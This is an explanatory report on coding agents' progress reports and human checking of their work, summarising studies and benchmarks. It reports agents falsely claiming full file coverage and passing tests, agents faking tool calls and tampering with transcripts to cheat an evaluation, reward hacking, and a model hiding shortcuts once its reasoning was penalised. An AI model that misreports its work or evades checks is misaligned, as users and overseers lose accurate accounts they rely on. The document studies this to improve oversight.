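### Plan, log and report

An agent's session can leave three records. The plan is what the agent says it will do, in prose or a task list. The action log lists its tool calls, such as each file it read or edited and each command it ran. The agent writes the progress report at the end.

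The model writes both the plan and the report, so if it wrongly treats a step as finished, the error can go straight into the report. The software around the agent writes the log, adding an entry whenever the agent makes a call.

The log can show that a test command ran, but not that the tests checked the right thing. It is also independent only as long as the agent can't tamper with it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

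### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' plans, tool calls and reports in 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' work with coding agents, and about 83% used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the steps in each plan and the claims in each report. To compare these with the tool calls, the researchers sorted all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

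Ellen's session can illustrate their measures. Say the agent planned to read the address code, edit it and run the tests. Its log contains ten calls, starting with a read. Seven are reads, three are edits and none runs the tests. In its report, the agent claims that it checked the code, removed an unused function and ran the tests. The first two claims each match one call in the log, and the third matches none.

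In the formulas, LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that appear in both records in the same order, even if other actions come between them.

| Measure | Formula | Ellen's session |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions) | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 |
| Divergence from the plan | 1 − (LCS of plan and log ÷ steps in the plan) | 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33 |
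| Drift toward the plan | (LCS of report and plan − LCS of report and log) ÷ claims in the report | (3 − 2)/3 ≈ 0.33 |

In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model each report without the log and asked it to list the actions the report implied. They scored each list from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the log, and the average score was 0.202.

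Both figures sound worse than they are, because to a large extent they reflect how short the reports are. The omission formula matches each claim to at most one action, so "I read all forty files" would count as a reference to one action, although any reader would take it to cover forty. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims. Even if every claim matched a different action, the omission would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. Short reports also lower the other score. A list of four correct actions would score about 0.13 against a log of 59, and the actual median was 0.14.

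The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. This difference was statistically significant, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state in their abstract that omission did not depend on whether the code was later changed or removed. The difference is far too small for a reader to treat an omission as a warning that the code will be changed or removed.

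### How much a good report should omit

A report that omitted nothing would be as long as the log, and Ellen would have to pick out three edits from among seven reads. Most reads and searches can be left out without harm. But the formula weights every action equally, so omitting the deletion of Pete's function counts no more than omitting a second look at the same file. Commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents, made up about 0.3% of the calls in the real sessions. A report that omitted half of the actions could be dangerous if these commands were among them, whereas a report that included them could be excellent even with 95% of the actions left out.

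Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion, understanding well enough for current purposes, is a better standard than any fixed percentage. Ellen's purpose is to decide whether to accept the work, so she needs to know what the agent changed that other code may depend on, how it checked the result, whether it did anything she can't reverse, and what it meant to do but didn't. Real reports seem weak on the last point. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps in their plans, but only about 5% of the claims in their reports concerned something they had not done.

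### Reports that drift back to the plan

An agent may be right to abandon a planned step, because it often plans before it has read the code and should change the plan when it finds something unexpected. The researcher Lucy Suchman argued in the 1980s that people also use plans as a resource instead of following them exactly, and that their actions look orderly partly because people reconstruct them that way afterwards. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, divergence averaged 0.357 and did not predict whether the developer would later change the agent's code.

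When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to resemble the log. The further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead, with a correlation of about 0.55. The median drift across all sessions was zero, so reports did not generally drift toward the plan. In Ellen's session, the drift comes entirely from the tests, which the agent planned and reported but never ran.

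Some of this pattern may come from the method. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified plans and reports by their wording, but classified log entries by the tool and command used. If an agent edits a file by running a command, its plan and report may both count as writing, while the log entry counts as running a command. An accurate report would then appear to match the plan but not the log. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but that adjustment would not correct for the difference in classification.

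Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the log failed to support, but the measure failed their own check. They used a model to judge the harder claims and compared its verdicts on 99 of them with a human reader's. The two agreed on only 55. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model classed 66 of the claims as supported, and the human reader 36. The researchers therefore concluded only that the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported was probably too low.

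In one of the claims checked by hand, an agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request, but its log showed it looking up the results of automatic checks and reading files, with no command that would create one.

### Reviews that skipped files

"I read all the files" is one of the easiest claims to check against a log. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test with five review tasks, around this claim. In three of the tasks, an agent reviews the code of a billing service, a set of infrastructure files, or a payments service that may be ready for release. In the other two, it checks 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection.

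Each collection fit in the working memory of every commercial model tested, so those models did not have to skip files for lack of room. The prompts asked agents to explain the scope of their review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the output of a tool call included at least one line that appeared in no other file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read what the agent had told the user about each incomplete review. The table shows the percentage of each model's runs with each result. Its last column gives the share of incomplete reviews in which the agent misled the user, either by claiming to have read everything or by not disclosing the gap.

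| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not disclose it | Falsely claimed full coverage | Misleading, if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95 |
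| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82 |
| **All 1,140 runs** | **32.1** | **13.3** | **18.7** | **35.9** | **80.4** |

Each model did 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews and did 40. Overall, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

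In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the proofs line by line. It named the folder that held most of the others, so a user would know where to look next, and called the unread proofs there "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

Counting undisclosed gaps as misleading is more debatable. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and a model can compile a file without reading it. The wording seems misleading as an answer to a question about scope, though somebody could reasonably disagree. Counting only explicit false claims reduces the misleading share of incomplete reviews from 80.4% to 52.8%. It also changes the comparison between models, since Grok-4.6 rarely made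 such claims but often left a gap undisclosed.

The definition of a touched file is lenient to the agents, because a file counted even if a search returned only one line of it. An agent could therefore touch a long file without reading most of it. Agents read every measurable line in only 19.3% of runs, and in about 18% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had read 57% of their lines, and its review still counted as complete.

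The choice of tasks probably raises the rates. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. The percentages therefore apply to long, demanding reviews and are weak evidence of how often an agent misreports a small bug fix. Asking about scope may also have prompted some agents to make a claim they would not have volunteered.

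*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a summary published on 5 November, still covered the same twelve models. The benchmark's published results do not include GPT-6 models, so it isn't yet clear whether newer agents give a better account of their reviews.

### Missed defects and delegated reading

The planted defects show what a user could lose by accepting a false claim.

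| What the agent did and told the user | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files without disclosing it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Unread text explains most of the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the lines needed to spot them, and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim itself does not explain the misses, because agents that admitted a gap missed the most. But a false claim does harm by removing the user's reason to check the remaining files.

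An agent that truthfully reports reading a file may not have checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof and asked it to sign off on it. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, and reported that every step was justified. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced the usual version.

An agent can divide a long review among subagents, other agents that each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

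Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. But the overall result was better for users. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600.

An agent that delegates is in much the same position as Ellen, because it has to rely on reports of work it did not do. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims "without verifying them". A mistaken claim can then reach the user through two reports without anyone having checked either against a log.

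### False claims in everyday sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked at a wider range of claims in the SWE-chat sessions. They began with claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories, and a few fit more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
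|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent explained a missing message by claiming that a tool never printed it in trial runs, but the user had a trial run that contained it |
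| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

Most of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the merge had happened and the tests passed, so a reader who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was concluding that the whole job was finished because some steps were. Because the sample includes only problems that somebody noticed, visible failures, such as a pull request that still shows conflicts, are probably more common in it than in reports generally.

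To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports and found that 162 of them (37.24%) contained at least one. A report counts even if its other claims are accurate. "Unfaithful" here includes claims that go beyond the evidence as well as claims that the log contradicts, so it is a broader category than OverclaimBench's explicit false claims.

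*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applies a stricter standard to the same collection and reports severe overselling of success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Severe cases had to be blatant and persistent, show malicious intent or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to users. This is compatible with the higher figure, since more than a third of reports may contain something a careful reader would correct even if few sessions contain severe overselling.

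Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (the medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes). The time excludes periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so it doesn't measure human effort. Some of the time was spent finishing the work. For example, the agent that had pushed to the wrong branch still had to deliver its changes. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Broken software would annoy users even if the agent reported it honestly, so the false claims may explain only part of the difference.

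Agents' reports of failure seem more trustworthy than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it. In four of the nine, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never been run.

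Users also complain about agents' false reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. False accounts of what an agent had done were the fourth most common of 23 types, at 10.3%. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but its user found that it had left one unchanged.

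Reddit posts cannot show how often this happens, because people can post only about what they have noticed. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures they rated as most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, and false accounts of an agent's actions were among them. Users often responded to misleading accounts by checking the agent's work themselves, which uses up some of the time they had hoped to save and may not catch every error.

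### Detecting unfaithful claims

A model can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims, compares each with the records from before the report, and looks for the four kinds of problem listed in the table. As a baseline, they simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
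|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1, an overall score | 93.1% | 80.4% |

One report described a list with "infinite scroll", where more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the difference, which the simple request missed. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command creates automatically, because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

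The detector did far better than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model judge. That judge used an older, smaller model and a different procedure, so we can't tell from the comparison which improvement mattered. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share the detector's errors. The detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so someone about to release software would need to look at the evidence for the important claims.

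An agent could avoid being flagged for false claims by claiming very little. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample reported adding a tooltip in seven places when it had missed one of them. If it withdrew the whole claim, the report would no longer be false, but it also wouldn't tell the user about the six tooltips the agent did add. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing evaluators with three reports on the same piece of work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. Evaluators should score the work the same in all three cases, but rate the accurate report highest.

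### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suspect that overstated reports come from the later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for responses that people or automatic graders rate highly. If a grader sees only the final message, convincingly claiming to have finished can earn as much reward as finishing. Admitting that half the files remain unread might earn less. Doing the work takes little more effort than claiming it when the task is easy, but much more when the task is long and tedious.

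This could produce overclaiming in two ways. The model may learn to exploit a grader that can't tell claimed work from real work, which researchers call specification gaming. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does what it reports. It could then learn to report completion rather than to complete tasks, and nobody would notice until it met a harder task. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The first problem calls for graders that inspect the log, and the second for harder training tasks.

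Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, but some evidence supports the first. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues mention a model that learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions of what tools would return. A model judge gave its predictions higher scores, but they did not become more accurate.

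OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. Their record might have been worse without the training. It may also carry over poorly to incomplete reviews, because an impossible task usually produces an obvious failure, such as a missing file, whereas an agent that stops reading after 150 of 221 files meets no such failure.

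Forgetting or losing count could explain only some false claims. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. Moments later, it told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick, and listed the file among its successes.

Penalizing a model for what it writes can make it less open about its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This penalty affected reasoning, not progress reports, but penalizing reports that admit to skipped work could have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues see a related risk in training agents against an imperfect detector such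 as theirs, because the agents might learn to evade it instead of reporting accurately.

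## Checking an agent's finished work: what returning users catch and miss

When Ellen comes back from lunch, she can check the agent's report by looking through its steps, opening the files it changed or running the program. But this takes time, and it helps only if she notices what is wrong.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent's finished work. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft system whose agent browses the web and runs code. It shows users a trace, a running record of the agent's plan, actions and reasons, with summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

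### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time. The table counts the final results, so it excludes errors that the agent or the participant corrected.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
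| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant would have seen the mismatch within seconds by looking at the cart.

In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to an appetizer section whose heading was already on the screen. In six of the aquarium attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

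Nine of the twelve users found parts of the agent's trace wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three ways to shorten the trace

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to marked-up screenshots. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to evidence. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, and then the agent's assumptions.

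Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 |

People did best with the specification, but each kind of summary had its own questions, and those for the specification may have been easier. People using the specification also spent longer and opened the full trace more often, so the extra reading may have helped as much as the format.

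The participants' explanations show why the flowchart could mislead. One person who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Visiting a museum's website, finding the prices and comparing them is a reasonable process even if the agent reads the wrong price. A summary of the steps leaves out how well the agent carried out each one. The full trace might show this, but it is too long for most people to read.

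A diagram can still reveal a missing or misdirected step. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people reviewed finished agent runs, using either a chat window alone or a chat window and a graph of the run. They could open each step in the graph to see its input and output.

| Error in the finished run | Caught with chat alone | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
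| One of three lists of books was never saved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews were saved again with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| A job applicant's fictional location counted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most with the first error, which appeared as a wrong connection. It helped least with the fictional location, because the step was in the right place and only its content was wrong. Every run contained an error, so the study can't show whether the graph also made people reject good work.

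How people used the evidence mattered too. Those who looked only at the output judged the work correctly in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the instructions and the output, judged it correctly in 17 of 23. One participant who missed an error had seen three CVs go in and three entries come out, and assumed the job was done.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

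Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original, and half the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

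g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and original displays, and s is a standard deviation that combines the two. J is slightly less than 1 and corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate the gap. For example, participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. Their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the gap is 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

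| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken, when the participant caught the error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the participant missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in accuracy is only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, two of which participants had rejected when using the original display.

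The intervals are wide because there were so few participants. The accuracy interval runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the time interval includes the possibility of no saving. The confidence interval for participants' confidence barely excludes zero, and it is based on only 11 missed errors with each display, some of which may be from the same person. Studies this small are better for finding out how people go wrong than for measuring how often they do.

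Still, misleading ticks may explain the rise in confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace indicated that the agent had met it, even if it hadn't, so a false claim deep in a long trace became a prominent green tick. Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have made the difference between the two displays smaller than it would be for someone in a hurry.

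### What the agent took for granted

Aquarium tickets cost less for residents of Washington State, but the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants in the first study noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one about it, and the other happened to be watching at the time. For a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. In both cases the agent did what was easier. The museum showed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to get the resident price.

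When the agent makes an assumption like this, no step in the trace looks wrong. But if a summary includes "assumes you are not a Washington resident", the user can correct it immediately because she knows where she lives. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the agent has treated something as common ground that the user never agreed to, and listing the assumption gives her a chance to object. Half the participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors.

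Code contains such assumptions too. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as a choice that the request does not mention, that the code depends on, and that could have been made differently, with noticeably different behaviour as a result. In one example, a model asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target wrote a program that returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers. In another, a login program scrambled passwords with MD5, which is too weak for the purpose, but the program would still pass any test of whether people can log in.

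All 180 programs written from deliberately vague requests contained at least two such assumptions, and the average was 3.8. Software could list them for the user, but not yet reliably. The best open-source set-up scored 0.66 out of 1 at identifying the same decisions as the reference list. A short list may therefore mean that the agent assumed little or that the software missed something. Two participants in the third Magentic-UI study suspected an omission when they saw a short list.

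Users also change their minds about what counts as correct. The aquarium's prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. One of the three also got only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough", although the task had asked for all of them. Others added items to their order after seeing the menu. Users can't list a preference beforehand if they discover it only when they see the result. Participants therefore wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent redo the work.

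### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each used a coding agent for six small jobs, such as totalling members' bills. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had a visible failure (the automatic tests failed and a comment explained the problem), and two had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

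Participants easily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced what people did in all 71 cases.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the job's requirements | 40 |
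| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone checked something, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In the billing job, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

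Nine of the 12 people who had this defect fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes into one. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

The experiment also shows that a failure can put people on their guard only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between, though those 11 cases involved only six people. Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had actually performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% after. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and one participant had begun to suspect a trap.

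A larger experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what must be true when a function finishes. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

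Plain-English explanations did not help overall. With inaccurate or incomplete explanations, people were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with good ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that model-written explanations increased people's trust in AI answers and were associated with poorer error detection.

### How developers oversee agents at work

Experienced developers do some of their checking before the agent finishes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them and identified four forms of oversight.

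| Form | When | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prior control | Before giving the agent a task | Write standing instructions, or list things it must never delete |
| Planning together | Before the agent starts work | Agree on a design, and divide the job into small pieces |
| Live monitoring | While the agent works | Glance at the log, and stop the agent if it goes off course |
| Later review | After it finishes | Read the changes, run tests and ask for corrections |

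The interviewees rarely monitored agents live and talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. The researchers suggest this was because the interviewees gave agents small tasks, typically ones that took a minute or less. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now often work for much longer. An early mistake in a longer run has more time to affect later work, so checking occasionally during the run may be more worthwhile.

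How closely developers reviewed the work depended on what it was for. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would expect him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

Most also used shortcuts. They took a sensible plan as a guide to what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as a necessary way to cope with more output than anyone can read. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often abandon planned steps, and every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed its tests. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is risky because developers then check less where they are least able to notice a mistake.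 In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people.

### When to look closer

Reading everything would catch more errors but could take as long as doing the work, so users have to choose what to check. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which even ordinary checking took up 22.4% of the session.

A check is worth making if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort it takes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Ellen's agent deleted a function other code needs, and that repairing the damage later would take ten hours. Searching for other uses of the function takes five minutes and would find the problem nine times out of ten. On average the search saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 600 minutes, or about 11 minutes, so it is worth doing. Reading all the code for the same purpose would take two hours,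 far more than it would save on average.

Ellen can't know these probabilities exactly, but some signs should make her look closer.

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted something or changed code that others use | Whether anything still depends on it |
| No test covers one of the requirements | One example that would fail if the agent had got it wrong |
| The answer rests on an estimate or an unstated choice | Whether she would have made the same choice |
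| The only evidence of success is the agent's own description | The result itself, such as the cart or the saved file |
| She doesn't know the language or subject well | The important parts, with someone who does |

Ellen's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is correct, and so is the model's. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured the probability that models gave to each piece of code as they wrote it. On two standard sets of problems, the average was typically above 0.90, whether or not the program worked. A long run of good results can also make people less careful. *Waypoint* cites evidence that people who repeatedly review agents' pull requests approve more of them over time and comment less on the code. Some of that trust may be deserved, but Ellen could still pick an occasional piece of work at random and check it thoroughly.

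Asking the agent to check its own work has similar limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors from their tools but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. It recommends that an agent claiming to have verified something should state what it checked and where. Instead of reporting "all tests pass", Ellen's agent would have to say that it ran the tests for the address code but not those for credit cards, so she would know to run Pete's tests before accepting the work.

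## Dashboards for several agents at once

Ellen had one agent to check on when she came back from lunch, but many developers now run several, each in its own window, and have to remember what each one is doing and notice when it needs an answer. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly work this way. On average, they did 49% of their coding with one agent and 45% with several, most often three at a time. They usually started a second agent to avoid sitting idle while the first one worked. One participant said that with five or six running, they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

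### What people lose track of

Unlike a colleague, who can phone or walk over, an agent that needs an answer may put its question in a window nobody is looking at, then stop work until someone opens it. The developers agreed that questions and errors needed an immediate response, but these were the signals they were most likely to miss.

After concentrating on one window, a developer could not remember or find the instructions they had given the agent in another. Others lost track of which agent was working on which feature.

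Long and colleagues identified five practices that the developers used to cope.

| Practice | What developers did |
|---|---|
| Planning | Divided the work into small tasks, chose one to follow closely, and wrote down goals and limits for each agent |
| Isolating | Gave agents different files to change, or separate copies of the code |
| Logging | Kept notes of each agent's instructions, attempts and decisions |
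| Observing | Arranged their windows so that they could see every agent at a glance |
| Triaging | Looked for agents that had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken too long |

Each practice took effort and could fail. One developer let agents work on overlapping code, then spent longer reconciling their changes than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another. Fitting several windows on one screen made them so small that details were easy to miss.

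### Three layers of record and a status card

The tool ParallelPilot supports all five practices and runs alongside a developer's usual coding agents. Long and colleagues illustrate it with an invented developer, Amelia, who has five tickets, or short descriptions of jobs to do. A language model warns her that two of them change the same file, so she should do one after the other. It also warns her that she can't test a new feature until an agent has built it. Palantír gave programmers similar warnings about conflicts, but only once they had started making changes.

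While the agents work, the tool records their progress at three levels of detail. The most detailed is the full history of each agent's actions and its conversation with Amelia. From this, a smaller model writes a "session memory" of the main decisions, changes and results, and a one-line summary of progress. Amelia can follow along with the one-line summaries, catch up after a break by reading the session memory, and check the full history if she needs to know exactly what happened.

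Only the bottom layer contains the action log. The other two are a model's account of the session. The agent doesn't write them, but they can still repeat its mistakes. If an agent wrongly tells Amelia that all the tests pass, the session memory may record that claim as a test result.

The dashboard shows each task as a card under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next". The card is blue while the agent is working. It turns yellow and blinks if the agent asks a question, hits an error or has been inactive for too long. In the example, Amelia is getting up for a break when she notices a yellow card. The agent is asking whether to skip a record that keeps failing to import or to abandon the whole import. She answers in the agent's own window, and the card turns blue again.

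A card turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, but moves to "Done" only after Amelia has checked and confirmed the work.

### More tickets, but little more control

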